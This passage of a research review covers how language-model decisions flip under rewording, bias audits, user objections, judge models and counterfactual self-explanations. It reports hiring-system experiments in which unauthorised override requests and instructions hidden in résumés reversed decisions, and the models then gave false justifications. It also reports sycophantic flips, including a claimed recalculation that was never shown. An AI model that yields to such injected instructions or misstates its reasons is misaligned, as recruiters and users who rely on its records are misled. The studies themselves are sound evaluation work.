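where K is the number of possible verdicts, here five, and pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. It is 0 when every run agrees and 1 when the runs are spread evenly over all five verdicts. If 12 of 15 runs give one verdict and 3 give another, it is 0.31.

They computed the entropy from 14 of the runs and counted flips against the remaining one, so that no run was used for both. The correlation between entropy and flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, and doesn't explain the difference.) In a fitted model, the probability of a flip was between 0.15 and 0.25 at an entropy of 0.05, and between 0.35 and 0.55 at an entropy of 0.4.

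When a provider returns no probabilities, a developer can therefore use repeated runs in place of the margin, but they are a weak substitute. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of the posts, yet 17.2% of its verdicts flipped after the point-of-view edits. A developer who got the same answer from GPT-4.1 every time would still know little about whether describing the case differently would change it.

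### What the edits really changed

The 24.3% is the highest of the averages across all four models, but it doesn't measure point of view alone, because the prompt also changed. For the original posts, the prompt named the forum and asked for the forum's labels, such as YTA ("You're the Asshole"). For the point-of-view versions, it left out the forum and used plain labels such as "At_Fault". The first-person rewrites kept the original posts' perspective, yet 21.3% of verdicts still flipped, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrites. Most of the effect could therefore come from the forum's vocabulary and labels rather than from who tells the story.

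The persuasion edits raise a different difficulty, because some of them add evidence. If a narrator admits to having reacted this way before, a reasonable judge might take that pattern into account. But simply denying any wrongdoing adds no information about the events. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Replacing his closing question with such a denial changed the verdicts of three of the four models from blaming nobody to blaming him.

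This was not unusual. Sentences meant to clear the narrator produced 1,404 changes toward blaming the narrator and 938 in the other direction. Most original verdicts already cleared the narrator, so there was more room to move toward blame, and the counts don't prove that self-defence backfires in general. They do show that writing a sentence to favour one verdict is not enough to flip the decision in that direction.

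Some flips may also come from faulty edits. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, but one reviewer marked unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

Changing only the instructions had a large effect too. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%, ranging from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format of the request matters more than the wording of the post. The comparison is not quite fair, because this sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, while more than half of the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party, and those were the most stable.

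Letting the models reason at length before answering barely made their verdicts more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three instruction formats in 69.2% of cases with reasoning switched on and 67.8% with it switched off.

### Names, credentials and framing

Errors are easier to identify in decisions such as hiring or sentencing, where some details clearly should not matter, than in the dispute about the tea, where nobody can settle who was right. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) wrote pairs of short cases in ten fields, including lending, healthcare and criminal justice. The two cases in a pair differed in one of three ways. Demographic pairs changed a name or a stated group, for example from James Smith to Jamal Washington. Authority pairs changed a credential or the source of a claim. Framing pairs stated the same fact in two ways,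 for example that 95% of patients survived or that 5% died.

Across 11 models, demographic changes flipped an average of 2.2% of decisions, framing changes 5.0% and authority changes 5.8%. In Basu and Chakraborty's control pairs, which differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, about 5% of decisions flipped. On average, framing and authority changes therefore flipped hardly more decisions than these minor edits did, and demographic changes flipped fewer.

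Finance is the exception, with rates of 22.6% for authority and 20.4% for framing. Without it, the means fall to 3.9% and 3.3% across the other nine fields. Hiring has the next highest authority rate, 10.9%. These estimates are rough because each combination of field and change has about 110 pairs, ten per model.

The authority flips are errors only if the source's credentials are not evidence about the case. In one finance pair, a company's figures stay the same, but the "strong buy" rating comes from either JP Morgan's top-rated analyst for the sector or a retail investor's blog. A model recommended buying when the rating came from the analyst and holding when it came from the blog. Basu and Chakraborty count this as bias, but a professional analyst may know things that the four published figures leave out, so an investor could reasonably give the analyst's opinion more weight. The study's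 highest flip rate is therefore in finance, where the supposedly irrelevant detail can be evidence. Showing that these flips are errors would require showing that such analysts predict no better than bloggers.

A similar doubt applies to universities on a résumé, though less strongly when the résumé already lists the applicant's skills and experience. It doesn't apply to names, and it doesn't apply to survival rates either, because the two phrasings of a survival rate state the same fact.

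The low demographic rate may not carry over to real cases. Basu and Chakraborty also built 200 name pairs from actual criminal records, and GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 7.5% of them. The 95% interval is 4.6% to 12.0%, so the result is compatible with the 5% baseline.

One proposal is to have the model only extract facts, such as whether an applicant's credit is good, fair or poor, and let a fixed formula decide. This lowered the flip rate of seven of the nine models tested, in one case from 5.5% to zero, but raised GPT-5.2's from 3.7% to 6.2%. Because the formula never receives the analyst's name, the name can't affect the decision, even where it is informative. In education cases, the rate of framing flips rose from 0.0% when models decided directly to 16.3% with the formula, probably because one changed label can move a total across the formula's cut-off.

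### Asking for a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking

Studies of bias in hiring models contradict each other, and one suggested reason is that they ask the models for different kinds of answer. FairFund-Bench, an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 full names on each of 12 profiles per field and asked five models for a score from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a ranking of four candidates.

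The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants on the five-point scale, about half the advantage that FairFund-Bench had reported. White applicants received yes answers 0.2 percentage points more often, but the interval for that gap includes zero. With an enlarged test, Vohra and Ravikiran could also rule out a ranking penalty as large as the published one in hiring, but not in lending or triage, where the estimates were less precise.

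A candidate's place in the list mattered at least about as much as the name. Being listed first gave a candidate an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, and the largest difference between groups was 0.049, though the data aren't enough to be certain which effect is larger.

The order of the options can determine the result of a bias test. Mozo Quesada and colleagues showed models two sentences and asked whether the first was the more stereotypical. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes almost every time, so it appeared to identify the stereotype with probability 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. Testing only one order would have produced one of these extremes as the result. On three-option questions, swapping the first two options changed up to 72.6% of a model's decisions on a topic. The swap never changed the decisions of Von, a decision model built to ignore order.

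Counting decisions can also hide a bias. When the text gave no basis for an answer, Jev chose "can't answer" 99.5% of the time, which looks unbiased. But when asked who speaks proper English, a judge or a line cook, it gave 0.64 to "can't answer", 0.36 to the judge and 0.00 to the cook. The decision is correct, but if a developer removed the "can't answer" option, Jev would choose the judge.

Vohra and Ravikiran compared group averages, which, like overall accuracy, can stay the same while individual results move in both directions. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found examples of this in their hiring audit, *Can AI Judge You?*. Surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes had no significant overall effect, but GPT-OSS-120B scored "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 on the same weakened résumé. On a legal résumé, another model scored the name from a protected group 23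 points higher than the other name. Roy and colleagues picked these examples afterwards from many comparisons, so some may be ordinary variation between runs, though a low score affects the applicant either way.

### Override requests and the reasons given for them

The hiring audit by Roy and colleagues covers 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs, judged by four openly available models. It also shows decisions that should have changed and did not. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but when asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted every version every time. The drop in score did not bring the decision to the boundary between yes and no. A low flip rate is therefore not good in itself, because a model that shortlists everyone never flips.

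Roy and colleagues then added a request from a user of the hiring system to waive a mandatory qualification for one candidate and shortlist them. With only the hiring rule in the prompt, the models complied 65% of the time. When the models were also told that users could not change the rules, or which users could, compliance fell to 6%. Marking the user's text to distinguish it from the instructions lowered it to about 1%. When an authorised administrator made such a request under the strictest setup, three of the four models complied every time. They were right to comply, because the organisation allows administrators to make exceptions. Whether a flip is correct therefore depends on who made the request.

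The stated reasons often changed along with the decision. In 2,191 comparisons, an unauthorised request or an instruction hidden in a résumé called for the opposite of the model's original decision. These requests and instructions reversed 93 of the decisions, and all 93 reversals came with new faults in the justification. Only 8 of the 2,098 unchanged decisions had new faults. In one example, the model changed its decision from reject to shortlist and its record of a required qualification from "not met" to "met", although the résumé was the same.

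The 100% share is unsurprising, because no accurate justification for the new decision exists if the evidence is unchanged and the request has no authority. A recruiter who reads only the record sees a qualified candidate and has no reason to look for the override. The recruiter could expose the flip by checking the qualification against the résumé, but not by checking the explanation.

### When the client's own answer changes

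A large change in output can also be the correct response to the input. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studied financial advice, where the output is a percentage to invest in stocks instead of a choice between options. The study used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. Of these households, 41% gave a different answer the second time. Bakshi and colleagues described 800 of them to seven models twice, changing only that answer.

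The recommended share of stocks moved by an average of 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among households whose answer had changed, the share moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating the same prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the movement came from the answer rather than random variation.

A person's willingness to take risks should affect investment advice, unlike a remark about the weather, so a model that ignored it would give bad advice. The fault may lie in the input, since one survey question measures a person's attitude poorly.

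How far the advice should move depends on how reliable the answer is. Bakshi and colleagues use a standard formula from the theory of psychological tests. If ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers and R² is the share of the variation in answers that age, wealth and the other facts explain, then a change in the answer should count for only

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

of its face value. With ρ = 0.47 and R² = 0.21, this is 0.33, so an answer one level higher should raise the estimate of the client's attitude by a third of a level. By this standard the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times too far.

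That figure depends on the assumption that every change between the two interviews was error, although the 2008 financial crisis came between them and some people had surely become more cautious. It also depends on the assumption that a model's advice when told that the answer is very reliable reflects its true view of how attitude should affect investment. If the reliability were 0.8, higher than in any retest of a single question that Bakshi and colleagues knew of, the advice from six of the seven models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times too far.

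Warning the models that the answer is unreliable reduced the movement, but it also raised the average recommendation for clients who had refused to take any risk from 4% stocks to 22%. That may be an improvement for a client who ticked the wrong box, but it goes against the clear preference of a client who meant the answer.

Asking the client whether a changed answer was intended worked better. In a further test, Bakshi and colleagues changed the answer by one level for each of 200 households, which moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. They then had the adviser ask about the change. When the client said it was a mistake, the difference fell to 1.9 points. When the client confirmed it, the advice moved slightly more than without the question. However, the replies were scripted and unambiguous, and a real client may be just as unsure when asked again.

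## Disputing a verdict after the model has given it

In the cases so far, the input changed before the model decided. In a conversation, a user can also object after the decision, often without adding any other text. The model then reads the whole exchange, including its own verdict, and decides again.

### A judge that repeats its verdicts until someone objects

Developers often use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) gave 100 such pairs to each of two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Of the 200 verdicts, 2 changed when the judges received the same judging prompt again, and none changed after a neutral request to reconsider.

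Dutta and Moharir then argued for whichever answer the judge had rejected. They either only expressed doubt, reported that outside experts disagreed, or gave reasons. Overall, 49% of verdicts flipped, and 74% flipped when the objection cited experts. The judges had rated their confidence at 70 or more out of 100 every time, so a low rating could not serve as a warning. Disagreement between the two judges was more informative, since 75% of verdicts flipped where they had initially disagreed, compared with 43% elsewhere.

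When a judge model has only two options, abandoning its first verdict looks the same as adopting the answer the user prefers. To separate the two effects, Dutta and Moharir ran a counterbalanced test in which the answer the user argued for did not depend on the judge's verdict. The flip rate fell to 19.4% overall and to 31.7% for appeals to experts.

One reason for the lower figures is that about half of these objections favoured the answer the judge had already chosen. If only the other half could flip a verdict, 49% would fall to about 24%. The verdicts should then also have moved toward the answers the user named, but the share that matched the named answer was 1.8 percentage points lower than after neutral re-prompting. Together with the 19.4%, this implies that about 9% of verdicts moved to the named answer and about 11% moved away from it. The judges apparently reacted to being told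 that someone disagreed, whichever answer that person favoured.

By the same arithmetic, objections against the verdict flipped about 18% of verdicts in the counterbalanced test, compared with 49% in the original test. The two tests must therefore differ in something besides the choice of target, and the 49% figure is less certain than the near-perfect repetition.

The 49% applies to someone who knows the verdict and wants it overturned, such as a developer whose model has just lost the comparison, while the 19.4% applies to users whose preference is unrelated to the verdict. Whether a user can bring the judge to a particular answer by naming it is a separate question, and the drop of 1.8 points is no evidence that they can.

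Newer judges have the same weakness to varying degrees. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on tasks such as spotting unsafe content. Between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed under repetition and other trivial variations. A single scripted objection flipped 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts and 32% of GPT-5's. When another language model argued for up to ten turns and adapted to the replies, 62% to 91% flipped, depending on the task. The study deliberately used borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from one collection, the scripted objections flipped 5 to 13 percentage points fewer verdicts, but the adaptive model flipped about as many as before.

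### Stating an opinion and disputing the answer

The wording of an objection can determine which model looks most reliable. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested this with a method called SycoLens. (Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy.) Each replay contains a question, the model's own earlier answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. A control replay is identical except that the user's line is missing. The effect of a line is

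Δ = (flip rate with the line) − (flip rate without it)

averaged over the questions. Without any objection, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on difficult arithmetic questions.

Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays on eleven frontier models. Most of the questions were short moral stories, which the model had to call wrong or acceptable. Some of the user's lines stated the opposite verdict, such as "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong." Others disputed the answer without giving a verdict, such as "I don't think your answer is right." The table shows the effects of these two lines on four of the models, in percentage points.

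| Model | User states the opposite verdict | User disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A company choosing between GPT-5 mini and Sonnet 4.6 would pick a different model depending on which column it used. Across ten of the eleven models, rankings from different opinion lines had an average correlation of 0.82, and rankings from different disputes 0.88. The average correlation between an opinion ranking and a dispute ranking was −0.01. The same pattern appeared with 80 new stories and reworded lines. The eleventh model, GPT-6 Astra, changed its first answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays.

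It is odd that the two lines affect different models, because they say nearly the same thing. With only two possible verdicts, telling the model that its answer is not right implies the other one. Naming an answer may partly explain the difference. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that three small models adopted the user's answer 14 to 50 points more often when otherwise identical objections named it. Huang and Zhang's lines also differ in how confident the user sounds, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of naming.

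Whether the two rankings are related also depends on how the model has to reply. When Huang and Zhang asked for a yes or no instead of a free reply, the correlation between opinions and disputes rose to 0.65. Part of that increase came from a general shift toward "no" under pressure. The correlation was 0.34 in the phrasing where this shift could not inflate it.

### Distance from the boundary

To approximate the margin, Huang and Zhang asked each model about each story 21 times. They counted a story as near the boundary if at least 4 of the 21 answers went against the majority. Stating the opposite verdict had an effect about 40 points larger on those stories than on stories where all 21 answers agreed, and disputing the verdict had an effect about 37 points larger.

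For Sonnet 5, the stated opinion had an effect of 91.7 points on stories near the boundary and 17.5 points on stories where all answers agreed. The same model would therefore show an effect of about 25 points in a test with one near-boundary story in ten, and about 55 points in a test with equal numbers of both.

Cases far from the boundary are not safe either. They made up most of the collection and contributed 60.5% of Sonnet 5's total effect. (Twenty-one identical answers don't prove certainty, since a model that gives the other answer 13% of the time could still produce them.)

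Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, so they could measure the margin directly. They define a suggestion's push as how much it reduces the margin. A model may flip less often because it started with a larger margin, even if the push was no smaller.

Yao and colleagues found a case that this account doesn't explain. When a user's follow-up named another answer, most of the models trained for conversation gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. A push of fixed size would have changed the loosely held answers more often. They interpret the result as compliance with the user rather than a response to evidence.

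### Two models with the same flip rate

Suppose two models each answer 100 yes/no questions and get 70 right. A user then disputes every answer, and each model changes 20 of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 2 of 70 | 17 of 70 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 18 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy after the dispute | 86% | 56% |

The flip rate is the same, but the dispute makes model A much better and model B much worse. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the general formula. If a is the initial accuracy, k the share of right answers that the model abandons and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then accuracy changes by

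(1 − a)·c − a·k

Disputing the answers helps when a is below c/(c + k). This threshold is 95% for model A and 29% for model B.

In Dutta and Moharir's judge experiment, 86 of the pairs had human preferences, and the judges initially agreed with them 68% of the time. Objections flipped 45% of the verdicts that agreed with the humans and 54% of those that did not. For these rates, the formula gives a threshold of about 55%. The judges started above it, so objections lowered agreement. Of the flips, 64% were harmful, meaning they went against the human preference. With the same flip rates but an initial agreement of 50%, that share would have been only about 45%, so it depends heavily on how good the judge was to begin with. In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of the flips after scripted objections went away from the correct label, and that share also depends on the judges' initial accuracy.

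Real models can differ much as A and B do. The moral stories have no agreed correct answers, so Huang and Zhang also asked six models to follow a counter through many rounds of simple arithmetic and say whether it ended above or below a threshold. When the user stated the opposite answer, Sonnet 4.6 changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, by 51 percentage points after subtracting the control. It usually redid the calculation. Its replies showed numerical work 15% of the time when the user didn't object and 70% to 91% of the time after most of the polite objections, and the large majority of the recalculations reached the correct answer.

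Haiku 4.5 did the reverse, flipping its right answers 16.5 points more often than its wrong ones. In one replay, the counter's true value was 87 and the threshold was 93.5. Haiku first gave 93, which was wrong but on the correct side of the threshold. After the user disagreed, it announced a careful recalculation, showed none, and gave 94, which was on the wrong side. When asked only "Are you sure?", Haiku changed wrong answers more often than right ones. So even this classification depends on both the model and the type of objection.

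### Room to recalculate

A model can redo a calculation only if its reply is long enough. Lee asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, exam questions and then told it that its answer seemed wrong. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, the model abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, within the margin of error. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the rates were 13.6% and 43.2%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Both rates were higher with the longer limit, so a single rate for all changed answers would have made the better setting look less reliable. Lee tested no model above 8 billion parameters.

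However, a model can change its wrong answers more often than its right ones without showing good judgement, because models tend to be wrong on harder questions, where the margin is often small and any push flips more answers. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) told eight models what the answer should be, without giving reasons. The models adopted the user's answer in 93% of cases where they had been wrong, but also in 76% of cases where they had been right. Huang and Zhang control for difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers that the same model gave to the same arithmetic question.

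Kim and Khashabi also presented the user's full argument in two ways. When it came as a follow-up from the user, the model sided with it 56.1% of the time. When the model compared it side by side with its original answer, that rate fell to 43.6%, but the gap in the rate between wrong and right initial answers grew from 21.1 to 24.6 points. A developer who wants a model to reconsider may therefore do better to start a fresh comparison than to continue the argument.

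### Evidence, pressure and the flip rate

The best reason to change an answer is new evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often models abandoned right answers under mere pressure and how often they corrected wrong ones after reading a relevant reference text. They then trained models to resist pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unjustified flips by 32.9 percentage points, but it also lowered its rate of justified corrections by 53.7 points. On another set, the same training improved both rates. A drop in the overall flip rate therefore doesn't show whether a model has also become worse at correcting its mistakes.

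A flip rate, whether high or low, doesn't show that a model can tell good objections from bad ones. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small models the unanimous answers of six simulated colleagues, with no reasons given. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when the colleagues were wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when the colleagues were right. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 18.4% and 5.0%. Qwen almost always followed the group, right or wrong, while Gemma mostly ignored the group, even when the group was right.

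To judge reliability from a flip rate, researchers have to subtract the flips that occur without an objection, then report abandoned right answers as a share of the right answers and corrections as a share of the wrong ones. They also need to break down both rates by what the objection contained and how close the cases were to the decision boundary. For moral verdicts, nobody can establish which answer was right, so researchers cannot separate corrections from errors. They can still check whether the objection added a fact or an argument. If it added neither and the model did no new reasoning, the flip shows that the verdict was unstable, even if the new one is better.

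## Asking the model what would change its own decision

When a refused loan applicant objects, the model may reverse its decision without revealing what the refusal depended on. The applicant learns more by asking what would have led the model to approve the loan. An answer such as "I would have approved you with an income of $52,000" is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed using such explanations in 2017 to explain automated decisions without looking inside the system.

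Researchers usually find counterfactuals by editing the input and running the model again, as Yousefzadeh did with the bail decision. They can also ask a language model to write one itself. That takes a single question instead of a search, but the answer is only the model's prediction of its own behaviour and can be wrong.

### Validity and minimality

A counterfactual explanation is valid if the model changes its decision when given the edited input. It is minimal if no smaller edit would change the decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests validity in a new conversation, because the first decision may influence a model that can still see it.

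Suppose a model refuses everyone with a credit score below 660, and an applicant with a score of 640 asks what score she would have needed. She can pay off debt to raise her score by about 5 points a month.

| Model's answer | Points to gain | Months needed | Result of applying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660 | 20 | 4 | Approved |
| 750 | 110 | 22 | Approved, 18 months later than necessary |
| 645 | 5 | 1 | Refused, still 15 points short |

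The answer 750 is valid but not minimal. It may lead her to give up, or to take a more expensive loan elsewhere, when she was four months from approval. The answer 645 is not valid, and she will find this out only after raising her score to 645. She can't tell from either answer that it is wrong. The lender could expose the error in 645 with one more run of the model, but would have to try scores below 750 to find that 750 is too high.

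A minimal edit is not always useful. If the smallest change that would get an applicant approved is being ten years older, she learns something about the model but can't act on it.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Ordinary text can be edited in too many ways to check whether a given edit is the smallest that changes the model's decision. Mayne and colleagues therefore built three tasks with few enough possible inputs to try every one. In the income task, the model used a person's age and education to decide whether they earned more than $50,000 (1,920 combinations). In the house task, it used the area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to decide whether a house cost more than $1.5 million (1,600 combinations). In the third task, it used age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to decide whether a patient had heart disease (1,936 combinations).

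The researchers ran each model on every combination of input values and recorded its decisions. For each input, they then asked the model to revise the data so that it would have given the opposite answer, and checked the recorded decision for the revised input. It didn't matter whether the model was right about real incomes or prices, because the test was about its own decisions.

To measure the size of an edit, they used Gower's distance:

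d(a, b) = (1/p) · Σ |aₖ − bₖ| / rangeₖ

where p is the number of features and rangeₖ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of feature k. Enlarging a house by 500 square feet covers 500/9,500 of the range for area, or 0.053. The other three features stay the same, so the distance is 0.053/4 = 0.013. Adding a bedroom gives (1/4)/4 = 0.063, which counts as a much larger edit.

The excess distance is how much farther the model's edit is from the original input than the nearest input that flips the decision. It is 0 for a minimal edit, and 1 would be the whole span of the data. Mayne and colleagues averaged it over valid edits only.

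The experiments covered seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3. One prompt asked for revised data that would change the answer. The other asked for the smallest such change, falling "just the other side of your internal decision boundary", and explained the distance formula. The table shows averages over the seven models.

| Task | Valid, any edit | Excess distance, any edit | Valid, smallest edit | Excess distance, smallest edit |
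|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 0.13 | 36.3% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 0.36 | 19.6% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 0.02 |

When the models were free to make any edit, they nearly always flipped their decision, but they changed more than they needed to. All of o3's edits were valid, with excess distances of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50 on the three tasks. When o3 had to raise a house above $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the data 46% of the time. That answer is correct but almost useless, because it doesn't show where the boundary lies. Even o3's best result, 0.16, is as large an error as telling the applicant to reach a credit score of 750 when 660 would be enough, since the extra 90 points are 0.16 of the range from 300 to 850.

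When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, most edits were too small to flip the decision. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, with 67% of its edits valid on the income task, while several other results were close to 10%. Across all models and tasks, 28% of the edits were valid and 15% were exactly the smallest that would work. More than half of the valid edits were therefore minimal, but this is weak evidence that the models could locate the decision boundary, because a model that always makes a tiny edit will succeed whenever the input is already close to the boundary.

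No model reliably gave answers that were both valid and minimal on any task. In further tests on Llama 3.3 70B, the trade-off between validity and minimality persisted under three other distance measures and 20 rewordings of each prompt.

### Why the models missed

A boundary that moves between runs doesn't seem to explain most of the failed edits. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times and mapped Llama's decisions again for each version. Only a narrow band near the boundary changed, and 91.4% of the failed edits failed under all 50 versions.

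The models may also be unable to calculate the distance. Those without step-by-step reasoning picked the nearest of four houses only 58% to 72% of the time, so difficulty with distances may have contributed to their errors. It can't explain o3's errors, because o3 picked the nearest house every time.

The most likely cause is that the models did not predict their own decisions. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. In these traces, the model compared the sizes of possible edits, but it treated the decision boundary as belonging to another system and did not predict its own answer. They then gave the model a six-step plan that told it to imagine receiving each edited house in a new conversation and predict its answer. The model followed the plan, but its predictions were often wrong, and validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

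This is not very surprising, because ordinary training doesn't reward a model for knowing what it would answer in other cases. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may do better, although the stronger models in this group had no clear advantage. None of the seven could test a proposed edit before answering. The researchers found the smallest edit by looking at the model's actual decisions, and any lender that can query its model could do the same.

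### Edits to ordinary text

Model size seems to matter in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model decided whether a film review was positive, or whether one sentence followed from another. It then made a minimal edit meant to reverse its decision, and classified the edited text from scratch.

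On film reviews, the smallest Llama model flipped its own decision 4% of the time, and the largest did so 89% of the time. For Qwen, the rate rose from 12% for the smallest model to 87% for the largest. Across all settings, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

That average obscures cases where the rate stopped rising with model size. On film reviews, Llama's rate was 90% at 8 billion parameters and 89% at 70 billion, though on the sentence task it rose from 63% to 89%. Qwen did no better at 72 billion than at 32 billion on either task. This plateau may be why Mayne and colleagues found no benefit from stronger models, since even their smallest had 27 billion parameters.

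When Kalyvas and colleagues asked large models for a minimal edit that would flip their decision, the edit worked in about 90% of cases, compared with only 28% when Mayne and colleagues did the same. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes one word but reverses its meaning, so a short edit can go far past the decision boundary, whereas adding 500 square feet to a house can leave it much the same. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, not whether a smaller edit would have worked, so their results don't show that the edits were the smallest possible.

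They also compared the edits with evidence that people had marked in the texts. In the largest models, 50% to 59% of the changes fell inside the marked passages, compared with 26% to 34% in the smallest. This shows that larger models more often edit what people consider important, which need not be what the model relied on. If a model had decided on irrelevant grounds, an accurate counterfactual would change those grounds and score badly on this measure.

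One version of the prompt told the model to list the words responsible for its decision and then change only those. With Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model on film reviews, the share of changes inside the marked evidence rose from 43% to 60%, which made the explanations look better to a human reader. But the flip rate fell from 92% to 82%, meaning that more of the explanations were false.

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking the model to list words first generally lowers the flip rate. Their averages support this only in comparison with a prompt that kept the first decision in the conversation, which had a flip rate of 65%. The rate was 63% when the model listed words first and 62% with the basic prompt. The three largest Qwen models do show the trade-off that Mayne and colleagues found. On both tasks, listing words first made the models' edits smaller but also made flips rarer.

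The studies agree that a model's account of what would change its decision has to be tested by running the model, and that better prompts do little to remove this need.

### Reasons instead of edits

A model can also explain a decision by giving reasons, without locating the boundary. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The observers were five other language models, which made each prediction with and without the explanation. For 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the observers' errors.

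A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. So a model's explanations do seem to contain some information about its own decisions, even if they can't identify exactly where a decision would change.

However, in roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it steered the car into the men.

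Models are also unreliable at naming the most important reason for a choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as drugs that differed in safety and effectiveness, and name the factor that mattered most. They inferred the most important factor separately, by fitting a formula to each model's earlier choices. The factor the model named matched the inferred one 61% of the time. The formula predicted the wrong option in about a fifth of cases, where a match was hardly possible, so the models may have been right about their reasons up to 76% of the time. Nobody was pressing the models in this study, unlike in the hiring audit, where the stated reasons changed to fit a request.

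### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. It also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A lender can't necessarily avoid these rules by buying a score from another company. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

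In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the court explained what information a person can demand. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

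The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the court presents it as one suitable way to inform the customer and does not require it in every case.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring for loans as an example. Article 15 requires such systems to be accurate and robust to an appropriate degree and to perform consistently, but the Act sets no maximum flip rate. The article also requires, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err. Those inputs would include the sentences that the JevOut search produced.

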